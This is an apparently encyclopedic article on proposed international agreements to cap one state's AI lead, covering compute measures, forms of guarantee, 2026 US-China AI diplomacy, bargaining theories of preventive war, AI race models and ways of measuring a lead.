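# International agreements to limit one state's or population's AI advantage over others

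## What a limit on relative AI advantage is

An international agreement to limit relative AI advantage would bar states, blocs or populations from getting so far ahead in artificial intelligence that they could dominate the rest. It would guard against a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. No such treaty exists, but researchers have written draft agreements and technical designs that bear on the idea, and some older arms treaties fixed the relative strength of their parties.

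Limiting one state's AI advantage over others is a different aim from the more familiar ones of making AI safe or slowing it down. If every state ran the same dangerous AI, none would have an advantage, but all might be in danger. Safety might be a small problem if only one state had powerful and perfectly obedient AI, but the risk of that state dominating the others might be severe.

### Compute, the frontier and why a lead might grow

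Developers produce a modern AI model in a training run, during which software adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until the model performs well on a large body of data or tasks. A run uses computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed, and often measure stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 10,000 of them running for 100 days at 40% of full speed would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

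Running a trained model (inference) takes chips, as training does, so a state with more chips can run more copies of the same model. A model's capability also depends on algorithms, and researchers keep finding better ones that get more out of the same number of FLOP. The frontier is the most capable AI that exists at a given time, released or not. A developer may keep its best model in-house, so comparing public products can give the wrong picture of who is ahead and by how much.

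The usual reason for thinking a lead in AI would be worse than a lead in, say, steel production is that an AI lead could create a feedback loop. Aarne and Petrie (2025) make this argument in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study commissioned by the research funder ARIA. The study concerns flexHEGs, tamper-resistant processors that would sit beside AI chips and prove or enforce how owners use those chips. Aarne and Petrie argue that an initial lead could speed up the development of the next generation of AI and of other technologies. AI systems already appear to accelerate the search for better algorithms. A state with more chips can put more of those systems to work on research, obtain better algorithms, and use them to build better AI researchers. While that growth continued, a state that had fallen behind might find it practically impossible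 to catch up.

The loop could turn a steady lead into a growing one. Suppose that AI capability could be measured on a single scale, that the leader stands at 100 and the follower at 20, and that both double every year. After two years they stand at 400 and 80, and the leader is still five times ahead. Now suppose that the leader's AI researchers cut its doubling time to six months while the follower's stays at a year. After two years the figures are 1,600 and 80, a twentyfold lead. Much of the case for a relative limit therefore depends on how strongly AI speeds up AI research, and on whether the speed-up stays with the state that has it. If followers can copy discoveries quickly, the gap may hold steady or shrink without any treaty. Aarne and Petrie treat a runaway lead as a possibility, and they point out that the prospect alone could lead states to act first, either to stop a rival's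 loop or to rush their own.

### Absolute and relative limits

A relative limit caps how far one party's AI may be ahead of another's, and a treaty could set it as a ratio, a share or a gap. An absolute limit caps AI at the same level for everyone, regardless of what others have.

If one state has 100 units of compute and another has 20, a common ceiling of 150 leaves the first far ahead and even allows it to add another 50 units. A maximum ratio of 2:1 requires the first to drop to 40 units or the second to rise to 50. The table shows these cases and a few others.

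| Rule and response | First state | Second state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 20 | 5:1 |
| Ceiling of 150, only the first state builds | 150 | 20 | 7.5:1 |
| Ceiling of 150, both build up to it | 150 | 150 | 1:1 |
| Ceiling of 30 | 30 | 20 | 1.5:1 |
| Ratio of 2:1, the first state cuts | 40 | 20 | 2:1 |
| Ratio of 2:1, the second state builds | 100 | 50 | 2:1 |
| Ratio of 2:1, both build | 1,000 | 500 | 2:1 |

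An absolute ceiling can narrow the gap only if it is low enough to hold the leader back or if the follower has the money and chips to build up to it. With a ceiling of 30, the first state gives up 70 units and the second gives up nothing. With a ceiling of 150, the gap depends on who builds, which the agreement does not regulate below the ceiling.

The last row shows the opposite problem, since a ratio permits any amount of AI as long as the parties grow in step. A 2:1 rule that allows levels of 1,000 and 500 does not help a government that fears humans will lose control of AI or that AI will help a terrorist make a pathogen. Conversely, Aarne and Petrie argue that a comprehensive agreement could fully deal with loss of control and the other direct dangers, yet the destabilising contest for advantage could remain.

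The two kinds of limit can also conflict. Bringing the second state up to 50 satisfies the ratio, but it raises the joint total from 120 to 150 and means more states have powerful AI. Someone who wants less AI in the world would prefer to cut the first state to 40, the option that the first state has most reason to refuse.

The effect of a limit depends on whether it applies to the ratio, the share or the gap. Suppose the first state starts with 100 units of compute and the second with 20. The first then has five times as much, 83% of their combined total, and 80 more units. If both stocks grow tenfold, the ratio and the share stay the same, but the gap widens to 800 units. A rule that compares only these two states also does nothing for a third state with, say, 2 units.

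### Seven forms of guarantee

Aarne and Petrie use the term balance-of-power guarantee for an assurance that AI development will not much change the relative strength of a set of major states. They distinguish it from a sovereignty guarantee, which lets a state pull ahead as long as its AI does not threaten others' security. The baseline for a balance-of-power guarantee is the present balance, which may be quite unequal, so the guarantee need not mean parity, or rough equality on an agreed measure. States would have to negotiate which balance they were willing to enforce.

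Seven forms of limit have been proposed, which states could combine. States could cap the technical inputs to AI development, such as model size, data set size or FLOP. They could cap the total compute in each party's data centres. They could cap how well models perform on capability evaluations. They could leave development unrestricted but require, or at least expect, the leader to share access to its leading models. They could each hold a veto over the others' development or deployment. They could move all frontier development into a joint international project. Or they could leave AI unrestricted and keep their armed forces at roughly the current size, so that a state with a lead in AI could not use it to build, for instance, an enormous fleet of drones.

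The three caps differ in how easily inspectors could check them and in how closely they match what states care about. Aarne and Petrie judge caps on inputs to be relatively feasible, and such caps would stop a party from gaining an edge through scale alone. But algorithms would keep improving. Suppose two states keep to the same limit on training FLOP, but one doubles the efficiency of its algorithms every year while the other takes two years. After two years, the first gets four times as much out of each FLOP as it did at the start and the second only twice as much, though neither has broken a rule. The state with more chips is more likely to pull ahead this way, since it can use them to run AI researchers. A cap on total data-centre compute addresses that route, and Aarne and Petrie think tracking the semiconductor supply chain would be enough to verify it, without special hardware on the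 chips.

Caps on measured capability come closest to limiting AI advantage itself. They are hard to implement because they need evaluations that work even when a developer tries to make its model look weaker than it is. They also don't limit how many copies of a model a state can run, so a state that can run five times as many copies as another has an advantage even if their models are equally capable.

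Any of these caps could be absolute or relative. One figure for all parties sets a common ceiling, and different figures for different parties can fix a ratio. The other four forms need no ratio. Sharing works by raising the follower's level, as when the second state rises to 50. Aarne and Petrie allow that the leader might charge a reasonable market price for access. They doubt that hardware alone could enforce a duty to share, since a chip that blocks a model from running until others have received it would probably depend on a trusted third party, much like an escrow agent.

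In the simplest version of a veto, each bloc could switch off much of the other's AI compute by withholding an operating licence. A narrower veto would cover only new kinds of training run that push the frontier, or larger deployments of existing models, and would be harder to implement. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto often. It would be valuable because a lagging state could threaten to use it to press the leader to slow down or share. They say a joint project is a lot to ask politically at present, but they think something close to it could grow out of sharing or veto arrangements.

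States could check a limit on military size fairly well without special hardware. But the limit rests on the assumption that AI gives a military advantage only through new physical equipment, which may be false. Aarne and Petrie say AI might shift military strength without a visible build-up, through cyber operations, better strategy or very effective persuasion. They also note that a large civilian drone fleet is hard to distinguish from one meant for later military use. A promise about present force levels could also stop being reassuring if one state's economy grew far larger than the other's.

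Aarne and Petrie describe both types of guarantee as relatively radical and speculative, and concede that other causes could upset the balance of power even if states had completely equal general-purpose AI. Whichever form states chose, they would need to define a lead, check compliance and respond to cheating. They would also have to give the leader a reason to sign, which may be the hardest part, because under most of the seven forms the leader would have to give up or give away a very large technological advantage.

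### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have adopted none of the seven. The United States and China held official talks on AI in 2026, but nothing they have announced limits anyone's lead.

The Chinese and US leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, the September round of trade talks included the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, and both governments published the results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026),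 includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents.

The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet covers the same dialogue and channel under the name "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and puts the next exchange "by" November. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list uses "AI".

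Both governments' statements commit them to talk and to notify each other. Neither passage on the dialogue contains a ceiling, a ratio or a duty to share models, and even the duty to notify is vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. When EconoTimes published *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) on 17 November, public statements still did not settle who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

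American officials have been fairly open about not wanting more than dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post that Stan quotes. Trump's objection applies directly to any relative limit. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Straits Times report.

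Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The public evidence for this understanding is thinner than for the September outcomes because it consists of Bessent's account. The Chinese government's readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but it does not mention military AI specifically. Neither side had explained how the understanding would work by 28 November, when Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) was published.

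Even a detailed and binding version would limit only how states use AI, and the limit would be the same for a state with 100 units of compute as for one with 20. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", as quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese readout of that meeting does not mention a session. By early December, no report had appeared that officials had held or postponed the session, though they may have met without announcing it.

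The United States acts unilaterally on the gap between itself and China through export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and tend to preserve the American lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained after the leaders met.

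## Does limiting the gap make conflict less likely?

The main argument for a relative limit is that a large, sudden change in relative strength can make war a rational choice for the side losing ground. This argument comes from the bargaining theory of war, which has displaced an older picture of states simply seeking victory, according to Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025). The bargaining theory treats war as a failure of bargaining, because fighting destroys things that both sides value and some division of the stakes would have left both better off than war. The theory then has to explain why they didn't agree on such a division.

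### Fighting before the balance shifts

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) offers one explanation of how a shift in power can lead to war, and it applies directly to AI. Suppose a state expects its rival to be much stronger in a few years. The rival can offer generous terms today and promise to keep offering them, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise. Once it is stronger, it can demand more, and the weaker state will accept worse terms rather than fight. The declining state foresees this and may choose a war at today's odds over the peace it would have to accept later. Political scientists call the rival's inability to bind itself a commitment problem, and a war fought for this reason a preventive war.

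The argument holds even without hatred, miscalculation or fear of invasion. In Fearon's model, each state knows exactly how strong the other is, and both would like to avoid the losses from fighting. With AI, a state may be "declining" even if its AI is improving quickly, if the leader's is improving faster.

A small example shows how a limit could help. Two states, one rising and one declining, dispute a prize worth 1 in each of five periods. Each would lose 0.1 by fighting a war, and the winner would keep the whole prize from then on. The odds are even now, so fighting at once is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.4 to the declining state. If it waits, its rival can concede at most the first period's whole prize, worth 1. If the rival's chance of winning then rises to 80%, a war over the remaining four periods would be worth only 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the declining state, and the rival has no reason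 to concede more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.7, so the declining state fights. If an agreement held the rival's later chance at 60%, the last four periods would be worth 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the declining state. Waiting would then be worth up to 2.5, more than the 2.4 from fighting at once.

| Rival's chance of winning from the second period | Most that waiting can bring | Value of fighting now |
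|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 62.5% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The rising state also gains from the limit. A war now would give each side 2.4. If the rising state accepts the 60% cap, it can avoid war by conceding 0.9 of the first period's prize, and it ends up with 2.6. The other side would have gone to war to prevent it from gaining the strength it gives up. Under an old diplomatic custom, European states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. Fearon interprets this custom as a way of reducing the others' incentive to attack.

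The speed of the shift matters too. If the rival's chance of winning rises to 60% in the second period, 75% in the third and 80% from the fourth, the declining state never does better by fighting, even though the rival ends up just as strong as in the version that led to war. This is because the rival can concede enough at each step to make up for the declining state's next loss. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace creates. In his model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and a sufficiently patient state fights if its rival's chance of winning is about to jump by Δ, where Δ(1 − d) > d. If war destroys 10% of the prize, a jump of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 25%, the jump must exceed 33 points, and if it destroys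 half, no jump is large enough.

This weakens the case for relative limits in particular. An absolute limit that slowed AI down for everyone might avert a preventive war by spreading the shift in power over more rounds of bargaining, even if one state eventually pulled far ahead. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory to conflict between humans and AI systems and proposes a cap on improvements in AI capabilities. A relative limit might not help much if it set a generous ratio and let a state jump from parity to the permitted maximum overnight.

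Scholars disagree about how often wars start this way. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914, concluding that fear of decline made German leaders readier to risk a war but probably did not cause the war by itself. They feared the growth of Russian power, and a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there without provoking a war. But they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

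### Bargaining over power itself

If a rising state does better by limiting its own strength, it is odd that preventive wars happen. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out that most models leave out the obvious remedy, because they let states divide the disputed good but not the ships, troops or territory that decide future wars. In his model, each offer divides both, and every equilibrium is peaceful, however large or rapid the expected shift in power. The rising state gives up some of the means of exploiting its rival, so the rival no longer has to trust its promise of restraint. A relative limit on AI would be a bargain of this kind.

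Chadefaux gives several historical cases. In the eighteenth century, the French foreign minister Choiseul kept his rebuilt navy at about two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put French and German heavy industry under a common authority that could monitor producers and fine them. Germany could grow, but France would have early warning if that growth turned into rearmament. Chadefaux concedes that the founders also wanted a common market. He suspects that such bargains are more common than they look, since states often hold back without signing anything. That may be true, but it is hard to test.

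Chadefaux's result depends on what states can trade. They can't easily hand over knowledge or experience. Some capabilities can't be divided, such as a first nuclear weapon, so the rising state has to concede either too much or too little. When the same asset brings both wealth and power, a state that limits it also gives up wealth. He doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. In a version of the model where benefits and power are the same thing, war becomes possible again if one state values the future more than the other does.

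AI fits all three of these exceptions well, because algorithms are knowledge, a new model may have an ability that older ones lacked altogether, and chips used to plan a cyberattack can also be used to design drugs. The best reply is that algorithms need chips to run on. Chadefaux argues that intangible strengths mostly work by multiplying material ones, so states can offset them by adjusting the material side. If one state's algorithms get twice as much out of each chip, it could accept half as many chips, but the other state would have to know how good those algorithms are.

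Poor information about rivals is a separate source of conflict. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises work with Alexandre Debs on power shifts that come from deliberate military investment rather than economic growth. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the state expects an attack and does not invest, so peace holds. Preventive war requires uncertainty about what the state is building. On this account, inspections could prevent much of the conflict that people expect a cap to prevent, although peace would depend on the threat of attack.

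States also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct Russia's mistake because the Russians would not have believed a mere claim of strength, and revealing the war plan would have made it less likely to work. A government with an unreleased AI model that can break into its rival's networks would be in much the same position, since a demonstration would show the rival what to repair.

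### Whether an AI lead would shift power enough

The argument also assumes that an AI lead would greatly and quickly change each side's odds of winning a war. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the strongest form of this belief the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect the feedback loop in AI research to make even a small lead permanent, and the leader to develop weapons that easily neutralise its opponents. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to this prospect and concludes that there is a significant risk of war as one state gets close to building superintelligence.

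Fearon himself doubts that AI will have this effect between nuclear powers, as he argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy or disable nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, or build an almost perfect defence. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse at full scale, and the defender could guard against it with decoys, hidden launchers or bombs smuggled in ahead of time. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy.

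If he is right, falling behind in AI would not expose a nuclear state to conquest, and starting a war to avoid falling behind would do the state far more harm than good. In the five-period example, suppose war reduces the declining state's payoff by 1.5 instead of 0.1. Fighting now is then worth only 1 to that state, the same as accepting the first period's prize and losing everything afterwards. If war reduced its payoff by more than 1.5, it would rather wait.

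This reply is strong, but it does not cover states without nuclear weapons. Fearon also allows that AI could help a state take marginal territory, and he discusses Taiwan as a possible case. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Sarah Kreps argues there that the most dangerous time is a long period when nobody knows how capable rivals' AI is. She recommends faster and more open development, which is nearly the opposite of a limit, although treaty inspections might also reduce some of the uncertainty.

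Equality would not remove every reason to strike first. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a prize worth 1, whichever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning, and each loses 0.1 by fighting. Each can then expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, and no division of the prize can give both that much. Fearon doubts that leaders have often faced this situation, and he thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. Still, if AI gave an advantage to whoever attacked first, states would need to protect their forces or restrict particular weapons, because equality would do little to make them safer.

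### Equal or unequal strength

Political scientists disagree about whether equal power makes war less likely. According to balance-of-power theory, a state with far more power than the rest can impose its will because nobody can stop it. *The Balance of Power and War*, a course textbook, gives this as a standard realist argument for parity. Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It holds that a clearly dominant state has no need to fight and weaker states have no hope of winning, so the danger comes when a dissatisfied challenger draws level. On that view, a treaty that helped a follower catch up could make war more likely.

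The statistics give Organski's side modest support at best. In *Dangerous Dyads*, Bremer (1992) related seven factors to the outbreak of war between every pair of states from 1816 to 1965. When he examined the factors together, six conditions were associated with war. Sharing a border ranked first, and having neither state vastly stronger than the other ranked fifth.

Even the link between parity and militarised disputes may be an artefact. In *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, Gibler (2017) observes that states' relative capabilities change little over time and that states tend to enter the international system in regional clusters. Neighbours that entered together are often similar in strength, and they share other circumstances that may make them fight. When he accounts for the conditions of entry, the relationship between parity and militarised disputes from 1816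 to 2001 disappears. He finds no relationship between parity and war in that period either.

Averages over all pairs of states could also hide a strong effect in the few pairs that matter here. Beck, King and Zeng, in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, conjecture that the causes of war have tiny effects for most pairs, which were never likely to fight, and large and stable effects where the risk is already high. A bigger difficulty is that these studies compare levels of relative strength, while the commitment problem concerns changes in it. If relative strength barely changes, as Gibler says, the historical record contains few jumps like the one an AI lead might bring, so it neither confirms nor refutes the argument for limiting such a lead.

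Powell's work suggests that the risk of war depends on how each state's power compares with its share of the benefits, not on the distribution of power alone, as both theories assume. He calls a state dissatisfied if it expects more from war than it has now. If war destroys 10% of the prize, a state with even odds of winning can expect 45% from fighting, so it is satisfied if it holds half of the prize and dissatisfied if it holds a fifth. A state with an 80% chance of winning can expect 72%, so it has no reason to fight if it already holds three-quarters. An even or an uneven distribution of power can therefore be stable if the benefits match it. The other side can avoid war with a dissatisfied state by making concessions, but it may misjudge how much it has to concede.

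This favours some relative limits over others. A balance-of-power guarantee would not change any existing match between power and benefits. But a treaty that brought a weak, satisfied state up to parity could make it dissatisfied if it didn't also gain more say over trade rules, territory or whatever else it cares about.

### Relative gains

A relative limit is based on the assumption that states care how they compare with others. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), argued that this concern can block deals that would benefit everyone, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the difference. Suppose a joint AI project would bring one state 10 and the other 15. If k is 1, the first state values the deal at 5 and accepts.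 If k is above 2, the deal's value to that state is negative and it refuses.

Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the problem is severe mainly when there are only two states. When there are several, a state that refuses to cooperate with one partner risks falling behind those that do cooperate. In an article the same year, Powell argued that states worry about unequal gains when a partner could use them to win a war, and much less when war is too costly to be a real option.

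If Powell is right, a reliable limit on AI advantage could make other cooperation easier. A government could accept a deal worth 10 to itself and 15 to its partner if it knew the partner could not use its extra profits from AI to dominate it. The limit itself would be harder to negotiate, because any change in the ratio that favours one state comes at the other's expense. The United States and China are also so far ahead of everyone else in AI that the negotiation would be close to the two-state case, which Snidal considers difficult.

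### Closer races and safety

Narrowing the gap might make war less likely but an accident more likely. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

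When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more precautions, the follower would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8 and leaves a 20% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2 and leaves an 80% chance. The model also implies that openness about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because teams take more risks when they know more about each other. In Debs and Monteiro's account, by contrast, openness prevents a preventive war.

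This gives opponents of a relative limit a good objection, because an agreement that narrows the gap and then collapses leaves a closer race than there was before. Suppose an agreement reduces the lead from 0.4 to 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 20% without it, 5% while it holds, and 80% after it collapses. The agreement then lowers the overall risk only if it has more than an 80% chance of lasting.

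Supporters can reply that a treaty would lower enmity (e) as well as the lead, because a state that is sure nobody will dominate it has less to fear from coming second. At e = 0.1, even a lead of 0.1 is enough for full safety. But the objection is about what happens if the treaty fails, and enmity would probably rise again then, so this reply helps least in that case.

It is also doubtful that leaders use their leads to improve safety. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners. A national lead does little to relieve this pressure on a firm whose closest competitor is in the same country. If the agreement collapses, the harm depends on how close both sides are to dangerous AI at the time, which a ratio does not limit. Adding an absolute ceiling would give them more time to repair the agreement or negotiate a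 new one.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose once and cannot make deals. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), two rivals choose repeatedly as their knowledge grows. Progress comes at random times, some new technologies harm both sides, and whoever first develops transformative AI wins a large prize at the other's expense. The leader can also share some discoveries if the follower agrees to stay out of the race.

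The effect of the gap depends on the stakes. If near-term AI advances bring little benefit, a leader can persuade a follower not to compete when the follower is far enough behind. If those advances bring more benefit and the prize for coming first is also large, the two avoid a race only when the gap is neither too large nor too small. A follower that is far behind poses no threat, so the leader has no reason to share its knowledge. A follower that is nearly level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up. Paying the follower to stay out fails over time, because the leader stops paying once it is too far ahead to catch. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, and this arrangement can survive even if the two sides monitor each other imperfectly.

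In this model, narrowing a wide gap between leader and follower could make an agreement possible, but closing it completely could destroy that agreement. The safest gap would lie somewhere in between, and negotiators would have to find it. Stafford and Trager measure the gap in units of research that both sides understand, but leave open how to measure it in practice.

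## Defining and measuring relative dominance

Inspectors cannot measure dominance directly, and nobody can be sure that a state has a decisive strategic advantage until it uses it. A treaty would therefore need to use a lead that inspectors can measure as a proxy, and limit how large that lead may get and perhaps how long it may last. It would also need a rule about whose AI to count together, because the same stock of chips can look like a modest lead or an overwhelming one depending on the grouping.

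### Whose lead counts

In 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, five times China's 15%, and all other countries had 10%, according to *Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, so they are a fair guide to 2026 but not a current count.

Counting alliances barely changes that number, but it does change which states have obligations. If the United States and every other country except China formed one bloc, it would have 85% of the chips, or 5.7 times China's share. A treaty between blocs would have to bind Taiwan, where TSMC makes the best chips, and the Netherlands, where ASML makes lithography machines that TSMC depends on. Under a treaty between single states, a state that had reached its limit could evade it by putting its next data centre on an ally's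 territory.

Comparing companies instead of countries gives very different ratios. AI Futures Project estimates that Google alone has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, as much as all of China, while OpenAI has 5–10% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. In the group's scenario, China pools most of its chips in one national project with 10% of world compute, and the leading American company has 15–20%. That company's lead over the Chinese project is then at most 2:1, although the United States as a whole still leads China 5:1.

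A treaty could also compare populations, meaning any groups of people whose AI it adds together, whether or not they have a government. If C is a group's compute and N is the number of people in it, the ratio per person is

(C₁ / N₁) ÷ (C₂ / N₂) = (C₁ / C₂) × (N₂ / N₁).

The United States has five times China's compute and about a quarter of its population, so it has roughly 5 × 4 = 20 times as much compute per person. The approximately 6.5 billion people outside the two countries share 10% of the chips, so the average American has around 140 times as much compute as one of them.

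| What the treaty compares | American side | Chinese side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 75% of world compute | 15% | 5:1 |
| Blocs, with all other countries on the American side | 85% | 15% | 5.7:1 |
| Google and DeepSeek | 15% | 1% | 15:1 |
| Largest single projects, in AI Futures Project's scenario | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5:1 to 2:1 |
| Compute per person | – | – | 20:1 |

The United States and China cannot have equal compute both as states and per person. Equal compute per person would require dividing their combined 90% share so that China had 72% and the United States 18%, which the US government would presumably regard as Chinese dominance. Equal compute per person would be a reasonable rule for a treaty about who benefits from AI, but it is a poor measure of a state's ability to conquer others, which depends mostly on total compute. A small, rich state could have the most compute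 per person and still have too little in total to threaten anyone.

People inside an AI laboratory can also gain an advantage over the public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot see what happens inside these companies. It offers three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute between uses. A treaty that kept two states at exact parity would not limit this kind of lead. The treaty would also have to settle whether a company's lead belongs to its government. It probably does if the government can order the company to hand over its best model. Otherwise, including the company's lead in the national total may overstate the state's strength.

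### Chips, power, people and money

Inputs are the easiest to count, but calculating shares and ratios of compute requires a common unit because chips differ a lot. Chan (2026), in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, reported that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend chips in 2026 and that another Chinese firm, Cambricon, planned 500,000 accelerators. He also said that Chinese chips are likely to stay well behind Nvidia's in speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. Converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 requires choosing which of those qualities to compare. A chip with half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but the same memory bandwidth is equivalent to about half an H100 for much of training and close to a whole one for some kinds of inference.

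Spending is easier to find in public documents but harder to interpret. Chan compares the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 with Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years. The annual ratio is about 37:1 for the four American companies combined, but about 9:1 for their average. For AI chips alone, AI Futures Project cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones in 2025. It also estimates that export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies by 60%. If American companies don't pay this extra 60%, a 4:1 lead in spending becomes a 6.4:1 lead in new compute.

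Measuring AI capacity by electricity would make China look stronger than it is. China has a big advantage in energy, but AI Futures Project argues that chips are the scarcer resource in the near term. According to Chan, Huawei's large systems also use more power than comparable American ones for the same work, so comparing data centres by megawatts would overstate China's compute.

China might be ahead in another input, researchers, because it graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as the United States. AI Futures Project doubts that this makes up for a shortage of chips, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. It models an extreme case in which AI multiplies the pool of top research talent by 1,000, and finds that progress speeds up by only 25 times. This result comes from the group's own model rather than an experiment, but if it is roughly right, the number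 of researchers would be a bad measure of a lead.

These totals don't measure how a party uses its chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, assumes that a laboratory at full speed puts half its compute into making models more capable, 5% into safety research, and the rest into serving customers. If two states have 100 units of compute each, but one devotes 50 to capability research and the other 10, the first uses five times as much compute for capability research even though their totals are equal.

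### Test scores and months

Measures of output compare what the models can do. The simplest is the score on a single test, but a test stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the maximum. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. If a treaty limited the gap on such a test, all the leading models would count as nearly equal, even if their other abilities differed.

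Epoch AI, a research organisation, gets around this by merging many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. With an estimate of how fast the best score is rising, a gap in points converts into time:

lag in months = 12 × (leader's score − follower's score) ÷ points gained per year.

If the best score rises by 14 points a year, for example, a gap of 7 points is a lag of six months. If it rises by only 7 points a year, the same gap is a lag of a full year. The pace does change. Epoch AI found that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. So a limit of six months and a limit of 7 points are the same rule only while the pace stays at 14 points a year. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, a six-month limit would allow a gap of 14 points.

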